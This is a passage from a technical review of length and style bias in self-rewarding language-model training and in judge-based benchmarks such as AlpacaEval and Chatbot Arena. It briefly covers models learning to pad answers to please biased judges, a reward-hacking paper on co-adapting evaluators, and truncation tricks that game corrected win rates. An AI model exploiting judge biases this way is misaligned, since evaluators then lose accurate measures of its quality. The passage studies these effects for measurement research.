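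Restoring the contrast also made answers grow longer again. They averaged 1,820 characters after one round and 2,063 after two, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of the standard method. This is probably because many rejected answers now came from the original model, which wrote shorter ones. Some of the growth may also reflect better answers. The length-controlled win rate was 27.9%, against 19.9% for standard self-rewarding, so length alone does not explain the method's advantage.

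### Growth without self-judging

Most of this mechanism does not require a model to judge itself. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the model's answers doubled in length after training on fixed human labels. Iterative DPO with Starling-RM-34B, a fixed external reward model, also produces longer and longer answers when the training loss has no length penalty.

Indirect evidence comes from another run in the Llama 3.1 experiment. The researchers replaced the self-judge with Auto-J 13B, a separate model trained to grade answers, and did not update it between rounds.

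| Four rounds of training, labels from | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Auto-J 13B | 28.9% | 19.6% |

A raw win rate so far above the length-controlled one typically means the answers are unusually long. In the last round with Auto-J, the raw rate rose by 0.9 points while the length-controlled rate fell by 1.8. The paper lists no answer lengths for this run, but the win rates suggest that the answers grew and that an external judge can encourage length at least as strongly as a self-judge.

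Self-judging could still make the problem worse, because the judge changes along with the answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. If each update slightly increased the judge's preference for long answers, length would grow faster. A simple test would be to have each version of the model grade the same set of padded and unpadded answers and see whether its bias changes from round to round.

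### A reward that favours short answers

A self-generated reward can also push length the other way. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the model assigns to it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi_t(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is the text before it. A probability can't exceed 1, so its log can't exceed 0, and an extra token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. If a typical token has a probability of 0.6, each one contributes about −0.51. An answer of 100 tokens then scores −51 and one of 200 tokens scores −102. Picking the highest and lowest scores would usually make a shorter answer the chosen one.

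The shortest answer doesn't always score highest, because predictability matters too. An answer of 40 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each scores about −4, while one of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each scores about −24. But if every token has a probability of at most some number $\alpha$ below 1, an answer of $L$ tokens has a probability of at most $\alpha^L$. For $\alpha = 0.9$, this limit is about 1 in 38,000 for 100 tokens and 1 in 1.4 billion for 200.

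Repeating the loop strengthens this preference. With this reward, the ideal update raises the model's probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them. If $\beta = 1$, an answer that was 100 times less likely than another becomes 10,000 times less likely after one round. Any single long answer is improbable, so the update would tend to shift probability from long answers to short ones.

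Fu and colleagues do not derive this drift, because they assume that every answer has the same length. They use a bound like the one above to show that an unconfident model may need an impractical number of samples to improve in a single round. Their main theorem, which covers repeated rounds, limits how often the final model fails to put most of its probability on its own favourite answer. The influence of a poor starting model on that limit decays exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem does not guarantee that the favourite answer is a good one.

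The theory is meant to explain the success of methods such as Yuan and colleagues'. But their experiment used scores from a written rubric as its reward, and its answers grew longer. A reward equal to total log-probability would probably have shortened them, so the theory is poor at predicting how length changes in that kind of loop.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens would remove the direct penalty on length, and comparing two models can reverse it. The implicit reward that Chen and colleagues use to rank answers is also a sum over tokens, but each term measures how much more likely a token is under the current model than under the reference, so terms can be positive. For answers that the current model writes, the terms are positive on average, and longer answers tend to score higher. Before any correction for length, the chosen answers in their data averaged 1,031 characters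 longer than the rejected ones.

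## How the length-controlled win rate is computed and where it fails

The length-controlled (LC) win rate comes from a regression on the evaluation judge's existing verdicts, and the answers keep their original lengths.

### The regression

For a benchmark prompt $x$, let $z_m$ be the tested model's answer and $z_b$ the reference model's. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers $z_m$ as

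$$q = \sigma\Big[\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts.

The model term is the same for every prompt and measures how much the judge favours the tested model overall. In the length term, the fitted number $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, further increases in length matter less as the length difference grows. An answer one standard deviation longer than the reference gets a value of 0.76, and a second standard deviation adds only 0.20. The prompt term accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts, which would otherwise make the other estimates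 noisier.

The fitting has two stages. A regression across all the models on the leaderboard estimates the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each of the 805 prompts. Those values then stay fixed while a separate regression for each model estimates its remaining coefficients, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. To get the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities:

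$$\text{LC win rate} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. Swapping the two models, for instance, turns a score of 30% into 70%.

The fit also includes a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ to make the LC win rate harder to manipulate. A developer could cut a model's answers to a few characters wherever it was likely to lose and leave its best answers whole. The losses would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so the manipulation still worked, though less well.

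### One raw win rate, two corrected ones

Two hypothetical models have the same raw win rate. On half of the prompts, both models' answers are as long as the reference's. On the other half, Model A's answers are 1,000 characters longer than the reference's, and Model B's are 1,000 characters shorter.

| | Wins at equal length | Wins on the other half | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
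| Model A (longer) | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Model B (shorter) | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

This example omits prompt difficulty and the penalty to keep the arithmetic short. The standard deviation of the length difference is 500 characters for both models, so the length feature is $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ for A's long answers and −0.96 for B's short ones. A's model term is $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. Its long answers win 40% of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.41, so the length term must be the difference, 0.98, and $\phi$ is about 1.02. The same $\phi$ fits B, whose model term is −0.41. Removing the length term gives a predicted win rate of 20% for A and 40% for B.

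The method depends on this variation in length. Suppose A's answers were always between 1,900 and 2,100 characters longer than the reference's. The standard deviation of the difference would be so small compared with the difference itself that the length feature would be essentially 1 on every prompt, and the regression could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. The penalty on $\phi$ would push most of the effect into the model term, leaving the LC win rate close to the raw one. Real answers vary far more than this, but a milder problem could arise for any model that nearly always writes much more than the reference.

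### Evidence from prompting and from human votes

Dubois and colleagues asked several systems for concise or detailed answers and compared the scores with and without the length correction. A measure of content alone should change little when only the requested style changes.

| System | Raw: detailed | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | LC: detailed | LC: standard | LC: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
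| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 0613 | 23.2% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8% | 9.2% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |

The correction cut the typical spread from about 25% to 10% of each system's average score. The improvement is very clear for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but much less impressive for the others in percentage points, which papers usually use to compare models. GPT-4 0613 still moved by 12 points after the correction, compared with 14 before, and GPT-3.5 Turbo moved slightly more than before. Asking for detail still raised the LC win rate of every system except Mixtral. This test can't show whether the detailed answers were really better or the correction was too small.

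The other main test compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. That is high for an automatic benchmark, but the gain is small and somewhat uncertain (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also like long answers, so agreement with them does not prove that the correction removes the whole effect of length. It does seem safe to conclude that GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, gave more credit for length than the voters did.

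Simpler corrections did worse on this test. One averages the win rate on prompts where the model wrote more than the reference with the win rate on prompts where it wrote less. Its correlation was 0.95, and the truncation trick could raise a model's score by 41 points. Another divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96 and it resisted truncation better than the LC win rate, but its values can't be interpreted as win rates.

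### Is length a nuisance or part of the answer?

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, which in causal inference is a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. Switching models changes the judge's verdict directly, through the content of the answers, and indirectly, through their length. The correction is meant to keep the direct effect and remove the indirect one. But the regression uses only a character count, so it removes the effect of whatever correlates with length, including padding that sways the judge and extra material that makes an answer more complete.

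There are good reasons to treat length as a nuisance. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to give more detail raised its raw win rate by 14 points, although the instruction taught the model nothing. Three of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* favoured padded answers even under a minimal prompt. When Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the leaderboard, the largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, while proprietary models with shorter answers generally rose, GPT-4 0613 by 20 places. We would expect this pattern if some developers had been optimizing for a judge that favoured long answers.

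But the same judges were right to prefer full answers to truncated ones. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and can make it more likely to be correct. If a self-rewarding model starts with answers that are too short, as Yuan and colleagues' M1 may have done, some of the added length is itself an improvement, and the length correction may remove credit for it.

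The regression can't reliably separate the judge's bias toward length from real differences in quality, because it estimates $\phi$ mostly by comparing a model's results on different prompts, not by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. Model A won more often when it wrote more. The judge may have been biased, in which case 20% is the fairer score. But A may have written more on subjects it knew well, in which case its long answers deserved to win and 30% is fairer. The regression can also correct too little. If a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, it will lose many of the comparisons in which it wrote most, and the regression will underestimate the judge's bias.

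In self-rewarding training, a rising length-controlled win rate is therefore easier to interpret than a flat one. If it rises over several rounds, added length is less likely to be the whole explanation for the improvement. If it stays flat while the raw win rate rises, the answers may be padded, or they may be more complete in a way that the correction doesn't credit.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a related problem. A length correction can work on average across prompts and still fail among the answers to a single prompt. The paper tests reward models that pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. An existing correction, fitted across all prompts, left an average absolute correlation of 0.116 between length and reward among the answers to a single prompt, compared with 0.035 for the paper's own method. The paper likens this to the limits of the LC win rate, which adjusts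 the score of a whole system. A self-rewarding judge also chooses among answers to one prompt, so a good LC win rate for the finished model doesn't show that those choices were free of length bias.

### Moving the corrected score by changing the requested length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, shows that word limits can still change a model's length-controlled (LC) win rate. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow word limits, then ran AlpacaEval with limits of different strictness. With the same weights, the model's LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the limit. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 22.9%. The trained model's best score was about the same as that of Mistral Medium, a commercial model.

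Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since the strictest limits were a tenth of the normal ones, mostly under 50 words, and an answer that short has to leave things out. Even so, a developer could try several limits and report the best score. A gain of a few LC points between rounds of training is therefore weak evidence of better content if the typical response length also changed.

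According to the paper, many requests have no correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. Because no correction applied afterwards can recover what the user wanted, the researchers put the desired length in the prompt.

### Length-instructed evaluation

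The AlpacaEval-LI benchmark adds a maximum word count to 802 of the AlpacaEval prompts; the other three already had a length constraint. For each prompt, the limit is the length of the shortest answer from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and that answer also serves as the reference. A model's answer loses automatically if it exceeds the limit. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge compares it with the reference in the usual way, without seeing the limit.

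Because the reference is exactly as long as the limit allows, a tested answer can never win by being longer. The design doesn't remove any length bias in the judge, though, so a biased judge could still mark down an answer for being much shorter.

Leading models of the time often exceeded the length limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so on 49.3% of prompts, and Claude 3 Opus on 37.0%. Llama 3 70B Instruct exceeded it on only 10.2% and had a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo, at 38.5% against 29.2%. Llama ranked higher mostly because it kept to the limit more often. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%. The win rate therefore needs to be read alongside the violation rate, because it combines the ability to follow the limit with the ability to write a good answer.

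The training method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), builds new preference pairs out of existing ones. It skips pairs whose answers differ by fewer than 10 words, and makes two copies of every other pair with a word limit added to the prompt:

- In one copy, the limit is 10 words above the longer answer's length. Both answers satisfy it, so the labels stay as they were.
- In the other copy, the limit is a random number between the two lengths. The longer answer breaks it and becomes the rejected one, even if it was originally the chosen one.

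The model then trains with DPO on the old and new pairs together. The researchers started from 3,200 Open Assistant pairs, in which the chosen answer was longer in 1,894 cases and shorter in 1,083, not counting near-ties. Applying the rules to those counts gives 5,954 new pairs. In the combined set, the shorter answer is chosen in about 58% of the pairs that differ noticeably in length, compared with 36% in the original data. LIFT therefore reverses the usual preference for long answers, but it ties the reversal to a stated limit, so it trains the model to be brief only when asked.

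The effect was clearest in Llama 2 70B. After ordinary DPO, it broke the length limit on 65.8% of prompts and won 4.6% of comparisons. After LIFT with DPO, it broke the limit on 7.1% of prompts and won 13.6% of comparisons. DPO with Park and colleagues' length penalty fell in between, breaking 45.0% of limits and winning 7.7% of comparisons at the stronger of two settings. That penalty makes answers shorter in general but doesn't teach the model to aim for a particular length. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original length, the model trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all of them, while the LIFT model broke under 10%.

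On the ordinary benchmark, whose prompts set no length limits, the results for DPO and LIFT were mixed but mostly close. The LC win rate rose slightly for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 26.3% with DPO to 26.5% with LIFT, and fell for Llama 2 70B Chat, from 23.3% to 20.5%.

Length-instructed evaluation gives a cleaner comparison than the LC win rate when users specify a length. It can't replace a test without length limits for self-rewarding models, because the length growth at issue is in their responses to prompts that don't specify a length.

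### Formatting, tone and shared mistakes

Despite these problems, LC win rates remain common. *SP^2DPO* (2026) and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) use them to evaluate new alignment methods. Other papers use the regression for different tasks. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to personalized answers. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) uses a simpler version that fits a straight line to the judge's scores, without the diminishing returns that tanh provides.

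All of these adjust only for length, but formatting can influence a judge even more. In *Judging the Judges*, the same five judges compared 50 pairs of answers with identical content, one in Markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and the other in plain prose. On the scale used for their length-bias scores, four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76 in favour of Markdown, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. In a very small human comparison, two annotators judged 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

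DPO can amplify formatting in the same way as length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, and it turned almost every word into a heading. When they instead trained it to imitate the three-heading answers, the average fell to 4.4, so the contrast between the answers caused the increase. A self-rewarding judge with a slight preference for headings could start the same process, and the LC win rate would correct for this only to the extent that headings make answers longer. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include other features, such as the presence of lists, but the standard LC win rate does not include them.

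Tone is harder to measure than length. In April 2025 LMArena, the company that took over Chatbot Arena, noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones and introduced "sentiment control" to estimate how much this affected their rankings.

The correction also cannot remove mistakes that the training judge and the evaluation judge share. If both accept a confident false claim, training makes such claims more common and the evaluation rewards them, whatever the response length. Dubois and colleagues tested whether the choice of evaluation judge mattered by replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The order of the five models they compared stayed the same, but the scores changed considerably. Mistral Large, for example, scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 45.5% with itself as judge. The stable order is reassuring about favouritism towards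 a judge's own answers, but it provides little evidence about errors that all three judges make.

### Style control in human-voted rankings

Chatbot Arena has a version of the same correction for human votes. The site ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which rests on the same assumption as the DPO loss but estimates a strength for each model instead of a reward for each answer. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site added four features to that regression: answer length in tokens, and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For answers A and B, each feature takes the form

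$$\frac{\text{feature}_A-\text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A+\text{feature}_B},$$

followed by a normalization that makes the coefficients comparable. The division makes differences proportional. A gap of 20 tokens counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520.

Length was by far the strongest of the four features, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from their appearing in longer answers. Human voters seem to be influenced more by length than by formatting, whereas the judges in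 *Judging the Judges* were influenced more by formatting. The comparison is loose because one result comes from ordinary votes and the other from specially written pairs.

The correction changed the rankings considerably. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Most of Grok-2 mini's fall came from controlling for length, which alone moved it to 15th.

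Style control has one technical advantage over the LC win rate because it estimates a single length effect from comparisons across all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model. Even if one model always writes long answers, the length effect can be estimated from votes on other models, so it isn't absorbed into that model's own term. However, this method assumes that length sways voters equally whichever model wrote the answer.

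LMSYS acknowledged that data from ordinary use still can't rule out the possibility that long answers win because they are better. The group said it hoped to run randomized trials, which would address this causal problem directly.

Later rankings have extended the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also controls for how long an answer takes to load. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena (formerly LMArena), the site stopped applying style control by default to its search rankings in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A length correction that suits one kind of task may therefore not suit another. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two further biases in a new type of comparison, including a preference for the answer on the left.

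Developers now also optimize models for human-voted rankings. In April 2025, Arena complained that Meta had not made clear that the Llama 4 model it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that undisclosed private testing and unequal access to data let some companies overfit to the Arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's figures, including the share of open models on the leaderboard. The correlation of 0.98 that supports the LC win rate dates from a year before this dispute. Repeating the comparison today would be less informative, because a model tuned to please Arena voters could score well on both measures for the same superficial reasons.

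## Controlling length when preference pairs are chosen

Researchers can limit the effect of a judge's length bias by changing how they pick preference pairs. The judge and the DPO loss stay the same, but the training data have less contrast between long and short answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses length to decide between answers with similar scores. Chen and colleagues subtract a length penalty from every score before choosing a pair.

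### Actor, judge and meta-judge

Meta-rewarding training gives the model practice in judging, which Yuan and colleagues' loop did not. The same network writes answers as the actor, scores them as the judge, and, as the meta-judge, compares two of its own written judgments of the same answer to decide which applies the rubric more accurately.

In the experiment, researchers at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley and New York University first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had built from Open Assistant. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times with Yuan and colleagues' rubric. An answer's score was the average of its valid grades.

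To train the judge, the researchers took the answer to each prompt whose grades varied most, since the judge was least certain there. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. It tended to favour one position over the other, so a win from the favoured position counted for less. If the judgment shown first won 60% of the time, for example, a win from first place would count 0.4 and a win from second place 0.6. Each judgment $m$ then received a rating $\varepsilon_m$, fitted by maximizing

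$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n),$$

where $B_{mn}$ is the weighted number of wins for $m$ over $n$. This is the Bradley-Terry model again. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments became a preference pair, and DPO trained the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers. Only the first two rounds included judging pairs.

The meta-judge also favoured long judgments. The researchers therefore discarded pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second.

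### Letting length settle close calls

For pairs of answers, the paper introduces a rule with one parameter, $\rho$, between 0 and 1. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores among the answers to a prompt. The rule defines a top band and a bottom band:

$$\big[(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \big[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}\big].$$

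The rule takes the shortest answer in the top score band as the chosen response and the longest answer in the bottom band as the rejected one. At $\rho = 0$, each band contains only one score, so the rule goes back to pairing a highest-scoring answer with a lowest-scoring one.

In the earlier example of four answers and a biased judge, the scores were 4.27 for A (900 characters), 4.56 for B (1,200), 4.55 for C (1,500) and 4.63 for D (2,100). The scores span 0.36 points, so at $\rho = 0.3$ the top band starts at 4.52 and contains B, C and D. B is the shortest of the three and becomes the chosen answer. A is still the rejected answer because it is the only one in the bottom band. The length gap falls from 1,200 characters to 300, and B happens to be the best of the four. At $\rho = 0.1$ the top band starts at 4.59 and contains only D, so the pair stays the same. The rule starts to affect this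 prompt at a $\rho$ of about 0.19, where B enters the top band.

The rule doesn't override clear differences in score. If D were truly 0.3 points better, it would score 4.93, and no other answer would fall in its band at $\rho = 0.3$. As long as $\rho$ is below 0.5, the two bands can't overlap, so the chosen answer always has a higher score than the rejected one. At $\rho = 1$ both bands contain every answer, so the rule would choose A and reject D even though the judge scored D higher.

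Ignoring small score differences does little harm if they are mostly noise. If repeated grades for the same answer have a standard deviation of half a point, the average of eleven has a standard error of about 0.15, which is larger than the 0.11-point band in the example. However, the band widens with the spread of scores for a prompt. When scores run from 2 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.3, the rule treats a 4.1 and a 5 as equally good, and may choose a short answer over a clearly better one.

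### Four rounds of training

The paper compares meta-rewarding with a self-rewarding baseline, which has no meta-judge and no further training in judging. It describes both as having the same length control, but the settings in its appendix differ considerably. The AlpacaEval 2 results below include these settings.

| | $\rho$ | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
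| Llama 3 8B Instruct | – | 22.92% | 22.57% | 1,899 |
| After fine-tuning on judging examples | – | 25.47% | 25.10% | 1,943 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 0, with a length filter | 26.93% | 27.12% | 1,983 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 0 | 30.38% | 29.77% | 1,940 |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 0 | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 0, with a length filter | 27.85% | 27.62% | 1,949 |
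| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 0.32 | 32.66% | 33.29% | 2,001 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 0.32 | 35.45% | 37.24% | 2,064 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 0.4 | 39.44% | 39.45% | 2,003 |

The filter in round 1 removed pairs in which the chosen answer was longer than 2,500 characters.

From the fine-tuned starting point, the length-controlled (LC) win rate rose 10 points with self-rewarding and 14 with meta-rewarding, while average length grew about 3% in both cases. Longer answers can't explain gains of that size. The length correction also changes the estimate little, since the raw and LC rates never differ by more than two points. These results are much better evidence that self-judging can improve answers than Yuan and colleagues' original experiment, though the evaluation judge may still have rewarded formatting or tone.

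Meta-rewarding improved on Llama 3 8B Instruct in 17 of 18 topic categories of AlpacaEval prompts. The gains were slight in travel and in mathematics, where Yuan and colleagues' models had also improved little.

Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions that GPT-4 Turbo also judges, shows a smaller improvement.

| | Self-rewarding | 95% interval | Meta-rewarding | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
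| Round 1 | 23.2% | 21.5–25.1 | 25.1% | 23.2–26.9 |
| Round 2 | 26.3% | 24.2–28.6 | 27.4% | 25.4–29.4 |
| Round 3 | 28.2% | 26.2–30.1 | 27.6% | 25.3–30.2 |
| Round 4 | 27.3% | 25.3–29.5 | 29.1% | 26.8–31.2 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 20.6% (18.6–22.4), and fine-tuning on the judging examples alone raised that to 24.2% (22.2–26.0). The paper reports a gain of 8.5 points from meta-rewarding, but 3.6 of those points came from this fine-tuning, before the loop began. The intervals for meta-rewarding and self-rewarding overlap in every round, and self-rewarding scored higher in the third. Answers to these questions did not get longer overall, so length doesn't explain the rise here either.

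Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 8.12 overall on MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations out of 10. Meta-rewarding raised the score to 8.29, and self-rewarding lowered it to 8.03. The training prompts had only one turn. Meta-rewarding raised the first-turn score from 8.32 to 8.74 but lowered the second-turn score from 7.91 to 7.84. Self-rewarding raised the first to 8.38 and lowered the second to 7.68.

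### A length-controlled run that mostly lacked the rule

The self-rewarding baseline used the band rule only in its fourth round. In rounds 2 and 3 it had no length control, yet average length went from 1,983 characters to 1,940 and then 1,967. The rule therefore can't explain why length stayed flat in those rounds. The run is also slight evidence against the idea that picking extreme scores makes answers longer, since three rounds of picking extremes, with a filter in the first, added only 24 characters.

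The starting model may explain the difference from Yuan and colleagues' experiment. M1's short answers had a lot of room to become more complete, whereas Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through Meta's own preference training and wrote answers of about 1,900 characters. Self-rewarding answers in the Llama 3.1 experiment levelled off near that length, as would happen if the judge gave little extra credit for length beyond it. Short training may also have limited growth, since Park and colleagues found that answers kept growing as DPO continued. Each round of DPO ran for ten epochs (passes through the data), but the researchers kept the model from the first epoch in round 2 and from the second in round 3.

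The two runs also make it hard to isolate the benefit of the meta-judge. Meta-rewarding finished about four LC points ahead, but it had a stronger length rule from the second round onwards. Its lead was only 0.6 points after three rounds. The rest appeared in the fourth round, which included no judging pairs and in which $\rho$ was 0.4 for meta-rewarding and 0.1 for self-rewarding. This late gain could have come from an earlier improvement in judging, the stronger length rule, or both. Running both methods with identical settings would separate these explanations.

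### Changing the rule in the fourth round

The researchers tested different settings only in the last round. Each row below starts from the round 3 self-rewarding model.

| Fourth round of self-rewarding | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3, for comparison | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| $\rho = 0$ | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
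| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Filter out chosen answers above 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

With the rule off, the raw win rate rose by 1.5 points and the LC rate fell by 0.2, while answers grew by 96 characters. A developer who looked only at the raw rate would have counted this round as progress. At $\rho = 0.3$, the LC rate rose by a point, but answers became shorter and the raw rate fell by 2.6 points. These changes are what one would expect if the evaluation judge favors longer answers.

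But these effects are small. A win rate of around 35% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. Testing every model on the same prompts makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but the LC rates with the rule off and on differ by only about a point. The paper describes the model trained with $\rho = 0$ as excessively verbose, although its answers were only 5% longer than in the previous round. That fourth round also completes a self-rewarding run that never used the band rule. Over the four rounds, length grew 6%, from 1,943 to 2,063 characters, compared with 134% in two rounds of Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The run still had some length control from the filter in round 1, and the paper reports no run of either method entirely without length control.

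The length filter produced the lowest LC rate. It removes all pairs whose chosen answer is very long, including those where the user needed a long answer. In the remaining pairs, the chosen answer can still be much longer than the rejected one, so the model can still learn from them to write more. The peer-reviewed version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, published in November 2025, omits the filter result but has the same figures for the other settings.

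Answers had a stronger tendency to grow in the meta-rewarding run. Their average length rose from 1,949 characters to 2,064 between the first and third rounds, despite a $\rho$ of 0.32. In the fourth round, answers averaged 2,212 characters with $\rho = 0$, 2,127 with 0.3, 2,067 with 0.35 and 2,003 with 0.4. With $\rho = 0.3$, answers therefore grew in this run but shrank by 161 characters in the self-rewarding run, so developers can't expect one value to work in every run, or even in every round of the same run. The paper gives win rates only for 0.4, so it's unclear whether stronger length control also improved the meta-rewarding answers or only shortened them.

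### The meta-judge's drift toward high scores

Training the judge created another bias. When the meta-judge compared two judgments with different scores in the first round, it preferred the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time. By the second round, after one round of training, this had risen to 98%. Its bias toward whichever judgment came first also grew, from 44% of comparisons to 68%, and to 88% when both judgments gave the same score.

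Selection and DPO amplified a modest preference for high scores, as they can with length, and the judge became more generous. The meta-judge's preference probably grew stronger too, because it was the same network. In two rounds, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. The judge partly offset this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, even though the rubric awards whole points.

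The band rule adapts to this compression because its width is proportional to the spread in scores. But if quality differences almost disappear from the scores while the length bias remains, the top band will contain mostly long answers, and even the shortest of them may be long. This could be why meta-rewarding needed a higher $\rho$ to hold length steady, although the paper doesn't measure how closely scores followed length.

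How much the judge improved is also uncertain. The researchers had each model choose the best and worst of seven answers and checked whether GPT-4 Turbo ranked them in the same order. After two rounds, the meta-rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 61.6% of the time and the self-rewarding model 54.9%. After four rounds, the rates were 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings of Open Assistant answers peaked at 66.6% in the second round of meta-rewarding, then fell to 63.0%, roughly where it had been before the loop.

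A larger external judge didn't solve the problem either. The researchers replaced the self-judge in the first round with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model more than four times the size of the model in training. The LC win rate fell from 25.5% to 24.6%, whereas meta-rewarding raised it to 27.9%. The researchers suspect Starling's length bias was responsible.

### Penalizing length until the gap closes

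Chen and colleagues choose the strength of their length control by looking at the pairs it produces. Their method, DICE, starts with a model that has already had one round of DPO. In round $t$, the latest model $\pi_{t-1}$ writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and each answer $y$ gets the score

$$r_\alpha(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha\,|y|.$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which compares the latest model with the version before it. In the second term, $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters and $\alpha$ is the penalty per character. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, as usual.

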